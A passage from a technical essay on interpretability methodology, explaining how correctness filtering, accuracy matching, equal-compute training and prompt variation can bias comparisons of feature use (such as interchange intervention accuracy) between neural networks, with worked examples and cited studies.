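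In weaker networks it can matter a lot. Suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard. The network is 90% accurate on the easy ones and responds to the intervention as predicted on 80% of them. On the hard ones, the figures are 30% and 40%. Within each half, *A* and *C* are independent. The score on all inputs is 0.60, and so is the accuracy. The score on correct inputs is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.60 = 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

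Both numbers are accurate, but they describe different sets of inputs. Three-quarters of the inputs that pass the filter are easy, compared with half of the original set.

Filtering can mislead a researcher who compares models. Suppose a second network responds to the intervention exactly as the first does, on 80% of easy inputs and 40% of hard ones, but is 90% accurate on both. The filter keeps equal numbers of easy and hard inputs, so this network's filtered score is 0.60. The first network, which is less accurate, seems to use the feature more only because the filter removed most of its hard inputs. Filtering here creates a confound that favours the less accurate model, whereas with Model B it removed one that favoured the more accurate model.

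One way to avoid this is to keep only the inputs that both networks get right. If their errors are independent within each half, both networks then score 0.70. However, this set is easier than the original and shrinks with every model the researcher adds. If the researcher can measure difficulty, they can instead average the easy and hard scores with equal weights, which gives 0.60 for both networks and keeps the original mix of easy and hard inputs.

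### Difficulty and colliders

In that example, *A* and *C* are correlated because difficulty affects both. A gap can also arise among equally difficult inputs if the network has two ways of reaching the right answer.

Suppose a network can answer a question either by using the lower bound or by taking a shortcut, such as recalling the question from its training data. Each method is available on half of the questions, independently of the other. The network answers correctly if at least one is available, so its accuracy is 75%. It uses the lower bound whenever it can, and its answer follows a swap only in those cases. The score is therefore 0.50 across all questions and 0.50/0.75 = 0.67 across those it answers correctly.

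Filtering also makes the two routes appear related. Among correct answers, the network always used the lower bound when the shortcut was closed, but only half the time when it was open. This happens because correctness is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and selecting on a collider makes its causes appear related. Adjusting for difficulty would remove the gap in the earlier example but would have no effect here.

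Collider bias can reverse a ranking. In one of Pan and Pan's hypothetical cases, a model that relies on its written reasoning for 45% of inputs has a filtered score of 50%, while a model that relies on it for 70% has a filtered score of 31%. This reversal requires an unusual condition, which is that reasoning almost never leads to the right answer unless a shortcut is also available (in this case, only 0.1% of the time). When they raised that figure to 10%, only 3 of about 40,000 hypothetical models outranked the second model in this way. Difficulty can distort a comparison without such unusual conditions, and it is probably the more common problem.

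### How large is the gap in practice?

Pan and Pan measured the gap in four language models solving problems made of linked arithmetic steps. For each problem, they wrote an edited version that stated a new value for one intermediate step, and they used a program to compute the new answer. *C* records whether the model solved the original problem, and *A* records whether it solved the edited version.

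| Model | Problems | Accuracy (%) | Score, all (%) | Score, correct only (%) | Gap (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 58.6 | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

The gap is positive in all four models, though two of the intervals include zero. Filtering raises the scores of the two least accurate models the most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads GLM-5.3 by 4.8 points on all problems, but counting only correctly answered problems removes that lead and leaves DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.2 points behind. The samples are too small to establish which model really scores higher.

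These numbers may not hold for internal features, because the edit changed the prompt rather than the activations. The model solved the edited problem from scratch, so *A* depends heavily on arithmetic ability and almost inevitably correlates with *C*. The formula applies equally to activation swaps, but the gap could be larger or smaller there.

To see how much of the GLM-5.3 gap might come from difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that an edit could change. The covariance of *A* and *C* splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

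Cov(*A*, *C*) = Cov(E[*A*|*D*], E[*C*|*D*]) + E[Cov(*A*, *C*|*D*)],

where *D* is the number of operations. The part between groups made up 42.8% of the gap, or 3.1 points (95% interval 27% to 69%). The other 4.2 points lay within groups.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily from 75% with one operation to 30% with eleven, but the score on the edited problems fell from 92% with one operation to 32% with seven, then rose to 55% with eleven. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore still come from difficulty. When the researchers grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the answer, the share between groups was only 26.6%.

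They found no shortcut use in the main runs. Each problem came with a planted hint about the answer, and they looked for responses that matched the hint and either mentioned it or were wrong. This check would have missed a model that copied a correct hint without mentioning it, and 72% of the hints were correct, so the result is weak evidence against collider bias.

Filtering by correctness also tends to understate the use of any feature that leads a model to wrong answers. In a smaller follow-up test, the prompt told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on a "definitive" value that was wrong, and the model gave that value as its answer all 12 times. A correctness filter would discard all 12 cases and so lose the evidence that the model follows such hints.

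Pan and Pan recommend scoring every input whenever the right response to the intervention can be computed, and otherwise stating which inputs the score covers. But a response that matches the prediction is harder to interpret when the model's original answer was wrong. For example, GLM-5.3 solved 43% of the edited problems whose original versions it had failed. It may have used the new value properly, or the edited problems may have been easier because they supplied one of the steps.

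The same reasoning applies to other selection rules. For example, Tutek and colleagues compare faithfulness measures only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Replacing *C* in the formula with "gives the same answer" produces the gap for that rule.

### Filtering the training data

Methods that learn which directions to swap, such as DAS, often filter out examples the model gets wrong from both the training and test sets. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured the effect of removing the training filter.

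Their main test used simple multiple-choice questions, which ask, for example, what colour coconuts are after a sentence stating that they are brown. The feature was the position of the right option. DAS learns from an answer key, but their method learns to make the model reproduce the probabilities it gave to the options in the second question, so it can learn from questions that the model gets wrong.

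Without the filter, IIA was 0.9 points lower in Gemma-2-2B (89.3% against 90.2%) and 1.8 points lower in Qwen2.5-0.5B (97.8% against 99.6%). The second difference is well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 3 points). The models answered 87% and 82% of the training questions correctly, so there was little to filter out.

Even this small drop may partly reflect how the benchmark computes IIA, since it tests only on questions the model answers correctly. Muratore and Mathis also counted how often the swap transferred the model's own preferred option, right or wrong, on a larger set of test pairs. By that measure, the filter made no difference in Gemma (82.2% with and without it), and Qwen scored slightly higher without it (82.4% against 82.0%).

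The type of training target mattered more on school science questions, where Gemma-2-2B was right about 80% of the time. The researchers trained on all the questions and tested 589 pairs, including 111 in which the model got the second question wrong. In those 111 pairs, a successful swap carries the wrong choice over to the first question.

| Training target | Own answer transferred, all pairs (%) | Own answer transferred, second answer wrong (%) | Benchmark's IIA (%) |
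|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 94.8 | 85.9 | 70.0 |
| Model's top answer | 92.9 | 79.3 | 68.3 |
| Correct answer | 92.4 | 72.1 | 71.5 |

Without any swap, the first answer already matched the second in 31% of the 111 pairs. All three methods produce far higher match rates, so Gemma's wrong choices mostly depend on the same directions as its right ones. The errors must largely arise earlier, when the model works out which option to choose. A study restricted to correct answers could not have found this.

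Which method does best in the table also depends on the score. Training on the correct answers does best on the benchmark, which gives credit for correct answers, and worst at transferring the model's own choice. That choice is the better standard for measuring feature use, because the swap inserts the value the network encoded, even when that value is wrong.

Researchers can apply that standard only when they can find out what value the network encoded. The output shows which option a network chose, but not how Alpaca judged the lower bound, since a "no" could also come from the upper bound. In a similar case, where the value was a city's continent, Muratore and Mathis asked the model directly in a separate prompt. Its top answer was correct on only 44% of those prompts, and their method did worse than DAS on that task.

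### What happens when the model is wrong

Filtering out wrong answers can discard substantial evidence of feature use. On the price-range task, *Interpretability at Scale* reports an IIA for the lower bound of 0.88 on questions that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on those it got wrong. With an error rate of 15%, measuring only correct answers would raise IIA by just 2.6 points compared with measuring all answers.

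The 0.71 is more interesting than the gap. If Alpaca's errors were as consistent as Model B's, its IIA on those questions would be close to zero, because it would be wrong again after every swap. If swaps had no effect, IIA would be about 0.50, assuming the predicted answer changes in half of the pairs. The actual figure is higher than both, so the swap often led to the right new answer even though the model had answered the original question incorrectly. The lower bound seems to affect many of the wrong answers too, though less reliably than the right ones.

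*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines errors in more detail. The researchers studied two large language models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer immediately but did better if the prompt contained meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements. To find out what the models encoded at the dots, the researchers used the logit lens, which feeds the activations from an intermediate layer straight into the output layer and lists the highest-scoring words.

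The table shows how often the relevant items were among the top two, separately for right and wrong answers. The last row comes from another task, naming the last letter of a capital city.

| Item | DeepSeek V3, right (%) | DeepSeek V3, wrong (%) | Kimi K2, right (%) | Kimi K2, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34.0 | 55.4 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Their sum | 21.7 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
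| The capital's name | 58.3 | 47.9 | 57.5 | 41.6 |

When the models got the addition wrong, they had usually retrieved the two atomic numbers but failed to add them. Some of the errors on capitals, however, apparently came from not retrieving the name at all.

Filtering would lower the score for the atomic numbers. DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the two numbers were decodable on 50% of all questions but only 34% of those it answered correctly, a selection gap of −16 points. On correct answers, the sum often takes one of the top two places and pushes out one of the numbers, so the gap does not mean that the model encodes the numbers better when it fails. When a separate language model read the top 50 words and guessed the two numbers, it succeeded about equally often on right and wrong answers (82.4% and 83.6%). A filter can therefore shift a score in either direction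 because of how the score is defined.

The logit lens measures only decodability, but Brauer and colleagues also intervened. They used a simpler task, in which DeepSeek V3 had to add a given number to one fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. They replaced the model's stored activations at the dots in one question with those from a second question about a different fact. The model then gave the second question's answer in 13% of pairs. The rate was 22% (95% interval 15% to 32%) in pairs where the model had originally got the first question wrong and the second right. A weakly held wrong answer may be easier to displace than a right one. Keeping only pairs where the model got the first question right would have removed those in which the intervention worked most often.

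### Features that are present but too weak

Models can also make errors because a feature is not active enough. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". To choose correctly, a model has to represent the later word before it writes the article.

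The researchers broke the activations down into many sparse features with simple meanings and looked for ones that represent the planned word. Only the model with 14 billion parameters was right on more than 80% of the prompts that need "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion were in between. They had features for words like "accountant" but often wrote "a" anyway.

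Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts the models got right. On prompts they got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not. The second result indicates that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have a working connection from the planned word to the article even on prompts where they fail, but it does not show how much the features contribute at their normal strength. In these two models, far fewer planning features were active for wrong answers than for right ones, so the failures come at least partly from weak activation. The two smallest models rarely had any active, while the largest had many whether the answer was right or wrong.

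On prompts where "a" is correct, neither intervention had much effect. The models write "a" by default and do not need to plan for it. Counting only correct answers is therefore especially misleading here. The smallest models' correct answers are all "a", while the largest model's include many cases of "an", so a filtered score for planning would rise with model size partly because the mix of prompts changes. Scoring the two articles separately avoids that problem, but the smallest models have no correct "an" answers to score.

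Scoring the mid-sized models only on correct answers would show whether they plan in the same way as the largest one, but it would hide much of the difference in how often they plan. Measuring that difference requires scoring all their answers.

### Does feature use predict correctness?

The selection gap depends on how closely the response to an intervention is associated with correctness. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied nearly the same relationship so they could predict, without looking up the answer, whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a question correctly.

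Their best method takes a feature's encoding from a new question and swaps it into several questions the model is known to get right. If the resulting answers agree with the model's answer to the new question, the method predicts that this answer is correct. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

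This method had an AUC of 0.91 on questions about whether a price lies in a range, and 0.999 on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The method's score is close to an average of *A* with the new question as the source of the swap, so AUCs this high mean swaps from correctly answered questions succeed far more often than swaps from incorrectly answered ones. Filtering on the second question would therefore raise IIA considerably in any set with many errors.

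For some features, however, *A* and *C* are nearly independent, so filtering changes little. Huang and colleagues found that representations with higher IIA generally had higher AUC, but some in earlier layers had high IIA and predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. The atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3 may be a similar case, since the model usually retrieved them even when it failed to add them.

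A model can also be right without being certain. In the science questions that Muratore and Mathis used, Gemma-2-2B gave its top option an average probability of only 78% when it was right, so a correctness filter keeps many answers that the model was unsure about. Filtering on confidence instead would not solve the problem, because confidence can become a poor guide to errors when the inputs change. When Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign in the price questions with the lira sign, the AUC for predicting errors from the model's confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.63. The AUC for the swap method, which uses what the model encoded about the price, fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

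They propose that if two representations of a feature have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts correctness. This is sensible for forecasting errors, but it could distort comparisons of feature use between models of different ability, because it favours representations whose scores rise and fall with accuracy.

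## What does comparing models at equal accuracy show?

Accuracy matching compares only models that are equally accurate, whereas formulas and filters are meant to correct comparisons between models of different ability. If the matched models' feature-use scores still differ, a gap in accuracy can't be the reason. But equally accurate models can differ in many other ways, including ability.

### A precedent from consciousness research

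Neuroscientists who study consciousness have a similar problem. They compare brain activity when people report seeing something with activity when they report seeing nothing, hoping the difference reflects awareness. But people who report seeing a shape are usually also better at identifying it, so the extra activity may only reflect better processing of the image. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, call this the performance capacity confound.

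Two experiments equated performance. In one, volunteers had to identify a shape that a second shape masked. Two different delays between the shapes produced equally accurate answers, but volunteers reported seeing the shape about 10% more often at one of them, and this difference was associated with activity in the prefrontal cortex. The other experiment studied a patient who was blind in half of the visual field. To equate performance, the researchers showed faint images to the healthy side and high-contrast images to the damaged side, but this difference in the images could itself change brain activity.

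Morales and colleagues also examine the alternative of keeping only correct answers. In an experiment by Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim, volunteers looked for a patch of tilted lines in one of four positions. The researchers compared correct answers with and without awareness, so accuracy was 100% in both sets. They also subtracted the estimated effect of lucky guesses, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

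In a simulation, this subtraction barely helped. A correct answer without awareness usually comes from a weaker internal signal than one with awareness, even when neither is a guess, so equal accuracy on the selected trials did not mean equal capacity. Another correction, based on signal detection theory, worked better in the simulation but required strong assumptions about how brain activity follows the signal. Morales and colleagues conclude that the best method so far is to find conditions in which people perform equally well but report different levels of awareness.

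Their preferred design compares the same people in two conditions. Most studies of neural networks compare different models, which also differ in size, training data or random seed, so matching them on accuracy removes only one of many differences. Testing one model with different prompts is closer to the original design.

### What each way of matching holds fixed

| Method | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
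|---|---|---|
| Picking pairs of models | Measured accuracy on one test | True ability, training, types of error |
| Stopping training at a set accuracy | Accuracy at the stopping point | Amount of training, types of error |
| Regression with accuracy as a covariate | Accuracy, if its link with the score follows the fitted line | Anything the line does not describe |

The simplest method is to pick pairs of models with equal test scores, but those scores contain random error. Suppose the models in one family have an average true accuracy of 90%, and those in another 80%. True accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points within each family, and a short test adds random error with the same standard deviation. If a researcher picks models that score 85%, those from the first family have an average true accuracy of 87.5%, and those from the second 82.5%, so half of the original gap remains.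 The researcher could detect this gap by retesting the chosen models on new questions.

The rule for choosing pairs can also change the result. In *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write code and measured how much this changed the models' output on mathematics questions. They compared their training method, ATLAS, with several others at equal coding skill. For each threshold from 148 to 160 coding problems solved (out of 224), they looked at each method's checkpoints that met the threshold and chose the one whose mathematics output had changed least. ATLAS changed that output 12% to 15% less than two of the other methods, LoRA-Null and OPLoRA.

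Lin and colleagues also compared ATLAS with the same two methods by choosing the checkpoint from each training run with the lowest loss on separate coding problems. Average coding scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points, but ATLAS now changed the output 68% less. Comparing methods at a given skill level shows the smallest change each can achieve at that level, while choosing the lowest-loss checkpoint shows the change in the version a developer would probably keep. They measured output rather than feature use, but a feature-use score could depend on the choice of checkpoint in the same way.

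Stopping training at a set accuracy avoids the search for pairs of models with equal accuracy, but models that learn more slowly then get more training. The extra training matters because a network's activations can keep changing after its accuracy has stopped improving. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature, the networks learned the easy feature almost immediately. That feature continued to explain a growing share of the variation in the activations long afterwards, especially while the networks were learning the hard feature.

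A regression can use every model, not just those with a match. In its simplest form, it fits

*S* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂*A* + error,

where *S* is the feature-use score, *A* is accuracy, and *G* is 1 for one group of models and 0 for the other. The coefficient *b*₁ estimates the difference between the groups at equal accuracy. If one group's accuracies run from 60% to 70% and the other's from 85% to 95%, no two models match, but the regression still produces a value for *b*₁. That value depends entirely on extending the fitted lines into a range where one of the groups has no data.

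### Equal accuracy with different cues

Equally accurate classifiers can rely on very different information. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added textures to photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object during training. They then tested the classifiers on photographs in which the texture and the object conflicted, such as a cat with the texture usually paired with ships.

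In one comparison, two simple classifiers were trained on activations from the same frozen, pretrained image network, ViT-B/16. The first classifier was trained on images whose texture matched the object half the time, and the second on degraded images whose texture always matched.

| Measure | Texture matched half the time | Texture always matched, images degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when texture and object go together as in training | 0.894 | 0.891 |
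| Accuracy when they conflict | 0.725 | 0.037 |
| Share of conflicting images classified by texture | 0.089 | 0.851 |

The 0.3-point gap in ordinary accuracy cannot explain the 69-point gap on the conflicting images. Neither can decodability, because the network was frozen and both classifiers received the same activations for any given photograph, so object and texture were equally decodable for both. The classifiers must have learned to rely on different parts of that information. This evidence is behavioural, however, because Park and colleagues changed the pictures, not the activations.

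The pair was also chosen as an example, and its two classifiers differ in more than the reliability of the texture. Classifiers trained on undegraded images with a perfectly reliable texture reached an average accuracy of 1.000, so they had no equally accurate counterpart. Degrading the images lowered accuracy enough to make a match possible. The degradation probably explains little of the gap on conflicting images, since accuracy there averaged only 0.114 even without it. The size of the gap is less certain, since it was 38 to 40 points in similar pairs based on another network, ResNet50.

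Park and colleagues also trained entire networks in two stages. After the first stage, networks trained on images whose texture matched the class at chance level (10% of images) correctly classified 30.5% of conflicting images, compared with 8.8% for networks trained on images whose texture matched 75% of the time. The second stage used images with a highly reliable texture, and after one pass through them these figures were 4.7% and 0.2%. After 48 passes, ordinary accuracy was near 1.0 in all conditions, and every network classified every conflicting image by its texture.

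The additional training had made all the networks rely on the texture. This was not a ceiling effect, because the conflict test could still have shown differences between them. A comparison at equal accuracy therefore describes particular stages of training, and a difference at one stage may disappear by the next.

### Which level of accuracy?

The choice of level matters even when feature use stays the same. In the formula for yes/no tasks, *f* is the probability that a swap gives the network the intended feature value, and *a* is accuracy. If two networks have the same *a* but different values of *f*, their interchange intervention accuracies differ by

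(*f*₁ − *f*₂)(2*a* − 1).

With *f*₁ = 0.9 and *f*₂ = 0.7, the difference is 18 points at 95% accuracy but only 4 points at 60%. Matching at low accuracy can therefore hide a real difference in feature use. A regression with a single *b*₁ also averages over gaps of different sizes, unless it lets the group difference vary with accuracy.

In *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and report how confident they were. They showed the networks bright digits in strong noise and fainter digits in weaker noise, adjusting the contrast so that accuracy was 55% on both. The networks were still more confident about the bright digits. This bias was larger in networks that had learned to distinguish more digits, from two up to ten.

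In repeats of the experiment with networks trained to 65% and 75% accuracy, the bias still increased with the number of digits. The coefficient for this increase was 0.011 at 65% and 0.006 at 75%, so the effect was about half as large at the higher accuracy. Some networks in related experiments could not reach 75%, which made a comparison at that level impossible.

The same accuracy also means different things when tasks have different numbers of possible answers. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two digits but 10% of the time with ten. At 55% accuracy, a two-digit network is barely better than chance, while a ten-digit network is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. Kozyra and colleagues ran another version in which every network was at the halfway point for its task, 75% for two digits and 55% for ten. The bias still increased with the number of digits. But the networks now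 differed in absolute accuracy, and they note that "one cannot control for both simultaneously".

Their score is an output, like the texture choices, so we learn more from these experiments about how to match models than about internal features. If a result holds under both ways of matching, it is much less likely to depend on either one.

Matching networks at 100% accuracy is easy but uninformative, because a network that gives each right answer a slightly higher logit than the alternatives scores the same as one that gives it a much higher logit. A harder test or the logit difference can distinguish the two.

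### Why equally accurate networks can differ inside

A network's outputs do not determine its activations, which is easy to show for a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear steps. Its output is *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and its hidden activations are *h* = *W*₁*x*. Take any invertible matrix *G*, and replace *W*₁ with *GW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*G*⁻¹. The output is

*W*₂*G*⁻¹*GW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

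exactly as before, but the hidden activations are now *Gh*.

Suppose two networks each have a single hidden unit and compute *y* = 2*x*. The first multiplies the input by 2 and then by 1, while the second multiplies it by 0.2 and then by 10. Adding 1 to the hidden unit changes the output by 1 in the first network and by 10 in the second, so the second seems to depend on the unit ten times as much. Swapping in the activation from another input changes the output by the same amount in both. In two larger networks that compute the same function, swapping the whole hidden layer also has the same effect, but swapping a single unit may not.

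*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) mathematically describes all the ways such a network can reach the lowest possible training error. In some, the hidden activations can take almost any form, while in others, such as those with the smallest weights, the task determines how similar the activations for different inputs are. A network can make fewer errors on new inputs without being in the second group, so matching networks' accuracy, even on a large and careful test, would not guarantee similar activations.

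Braun and colleagues found that networks whose output stays stable under small random changes to their weights must have activations that reflect the task. This may be why trained networks often resemble each other more than is mathematically necessary.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but interchange interventions showed that they differed in how many hidden units the researchers had to swap to change the answer reliably.

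The researchers also studied ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, which was 99% accurate on the task, swapping a single attention head transferred the answer from another prompt more than 90% of the time. In another, which was 97% accurate, the smallest set they found that did this had five heads.

Both models depend on the transferred information, but one concentrates it in a single head and the other spreads it across heads. A researcher who ablated only the most important head in each might see a large effect in the first model and a small one in the second, and conclude that the second uses the information less.

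The number of heads also depends on the 90% threshold. In one recurrent network, the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three between two checkpoints, because the best set of three had just crossed the threshold. He and colleagues found that when a claim about circuit size was false by a narrow margin, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time. Establishing small differences in these counts therefore takes far more data than researchers might expect.

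Two networks can also have equal accuracy but encode the same features differently because they learned them in a different order. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, return to the networks that had learned an easy and a hard feature equally well. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one about 5%, but training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

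The dominance of easy features also distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

### Equal compute instead of equal accuracy

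Researchers can also train models with the same amount of computation and let accuracy vary. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) does this to study induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, these heads make "B" more likely.

The researchers trained some models only on natural text and others on natural text mixed with short, repeated random sequences. They ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction behaviour (at least one per layer), and separately ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on a set of simple pattern tasks, as a percentage of each model's accuracy before ablation. The last column subtracts the effect of random ablation.

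| Parameters | Training text | Induction heads (%) | Random heads (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural only | −22.6 | +17.0 | −39.6 |
| | With repeated sequences | −4.9 | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| 0.5 billion | Natural only | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| | With repeated sequences | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.1 |
| 1 billion | Natural only | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| | With repeated sequences | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |

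Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained only on natural text depend more on their induction heads, because ablating those heads hurts them most at every size. The last column supports this for the smallest and largest models but not for the middle size, where the order reverses. Random ablation improved the smallest natural-text model by 17%, so some of the other differences may also be noise.

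Training models with equal compute does not remove the performance confound. Before ablation, the largest natural-text model was clearly more accurate on these tasks than the models trained with repeated sequences, so its larger drop in accuracy after ablation could partly reflect its higher ability. The smaller models were about equally accurate on the tasks, so comparing them is closer to comparing models at equal accuracy, although the natural-text models still predicted ordinary text better.

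Matching models on compute has an advantage because researchers set compute before training starts, so it can't be a result of the features the model learns to use. This comparison suits questions about the overall effect of the training data, including effects that come from changes in the model's ability. Matching on accuracy measures the effect that remains when the models perform equally well, which can differ from the overall effect.

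### A less able model as a baseline

Some studies include a weaker model to find out how much a probe can learn from the input alone. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 slightly awkward requests, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 of them. A probe on its activations just before its reply predicted which requests these would be with a balanced accuracy of 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5.

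The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the replies. Its activations could not contain the larger model's decision, so the probe must have detected something about the requests, probably how ambiguous they were. Without this baseline, a reader might have taken the full 0.866 as evidence of an internal decision.

The remaining 14 points are harder to interpret because, as Jalal-Kamali points out, the larger model may encode the requests in more detail. The baseline accounts for what a weak model can encode, but not for the extra information a more able model encodes, whether or not that information affects the reply. An equally able model that responds differently to the same requests would be a better control. The margin is also imprecise, since with only 100 requests each probe's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points.

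Ablation gives better evidence that the model uses this information. Removing the direction that separated the two kinds of request reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 requests, and from 23 to 5 on another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 questions, respectively.

### When accuracy depends on the feature

If using a feature raises accuracy, equally accurate models will also tend to use it equally. This probably affects the texture experiments. As the texture became more reliable in training, the average accuracy of the classifiers on frozen networks rose from 0.579 to 1.000, and the share of conflicting images they classified by texture rose from 0.049 to 0.855. The networks stayed the same, so most of the extra accuracy must have come from the texture. A regression that adjusted for accuracy would hide part of the effect that Park and colleagues wanted to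 measure.

Internal representations can affect accuracy too. *The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* reports on more than 60 vision models trained to be more or less similar to a reference, such as another network or recorded brain responses. The models trained to be less similar did worse at their task. If similarity helps performance, comparing only equally accurate models will underestimate how much models differ in similarity. But the result doesn't identify which features matter, and pushing activations away from a reference may harm a model in other ways.

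### Equal scores with different errors

Two models can have the same accuracy but fail on different questions. *QuoteBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models handle commands, found that models with similar total scores failed on different types of operation. Some lower-scoring models also did well on particular types of operation.

These differences can create a false gap in feature use when a researcher combines accuracy matching with correctness filtering. Model B, which ignores negation, and a Model C that errs at random in 20% of its runs are both 80% accurate, so they count as matched. Filtering then raises only Model B's score, which creates a 20-point difference even if both models always use the lower bound.

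Matching accuracy separately for plain and negated questions would have exposed the problem, because Model B is right on all the plain questions and none of the negated ones, while Model C is right on about 80% of each. But the more types of question a researcher separates, the fewer models will match on all of them.

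## Can prompts and examples change ability while the feature stays fixed?

Testing one model under several prompts avoids the differences that remain between equally accurate models. The researcher keeps the weights and test questions the same and changes the model's accuracy by giving it more or better examples, different instructions or an easier answer format. The researcher can then plot the feature-use score against accuracy, with one point per prompt, to see how the score changes with ability.

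### Reading the plot

Suppose two models, D and E, answer yes/no questions about whether an amount is above a lower bound. A researcher tests each model with zero, four and sixteen examples in the prompt, and measures accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) each time.

| Examples in the prompt | D: accuracy (%) | D: IIA (%) | E: accuracy (%) | E: IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58 | 70 | 58 |
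| 4 | 75 | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| 16 | 90 | 82 | 90 | 66 |

Without examples, both models have an IIA of 58%, so they seem to use the lower bound equally. With sixteen examples, both are 90% accurate, but D's IIA is 16 points higher. A gap in IIA between two models at equal accuracy suggests a difference in feature use that accuracy cannot explain.

IIA rises steadily with accuracy in both models, by 8 points for every 10 points of accuracy in D and by 4 in E. Under the formula for yes/no tasks, the slope is 2*f* − 1, where *f* is the probability that a swap gives the network the intended feature value, so *f* is 0.9 in D and 0.7 in E under every prompt. The examples improved the rest of the computation but did not change feature use, so the rise in IIA within each model is entirely a performance confound.

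A rising line can also mean that examples make a model use the feature more. If *f* in D had grown from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, its scores would have been 54%, 65% and 82%. A line through the first and last points would reach about 45% at chance accuracy, where the formula requires 50%. In real data, noise or correlated errors could easily hide that difference.

A flat line would suggest that the score does not depend on ability over the tested range, as researchers comparing models would hope. But the line could also be flat because two opposite effects cancel out or because the score is stuck at its minimum.

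Suppose the researcher tells D to compare the amount with the lower bound before answering. Accuracy is 75%, the same as with four examples, but IIA is 75% instead of 70%. The model, the questions and the accuracy are all the same, so the instruction must have affected IIA through something other than accuracy, perhaps by making D rely more on the lower bound.

The design therefore depends on the assumption that a prompt affects the feature-use score only through ability. Statisticians make the same kind of assumption when they use an instrumental variable, which must influence the outcome only through the cause they are studying. There is a good deal of evidence against this assumption for prompts.

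### Prompts change the representations too

A prompt can directly strengthen or weaken a representation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), every model represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference was typically larger in earlier, less capable models. So an instruction that mentions a feature could strengthen a model's representation of it without improving ability, and by different amounts in different models.

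Prompts also rearrange the representations of different inputs relative to one another. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same inputs under two prompts, and tries to map the first set onto the second using increasingly flexible transformations. The simplest moves all the activations by the same amount. Each more flexible transformation brought the model's answers closer to those it gave under the second prompt, so the rearrangement affects behaviour.

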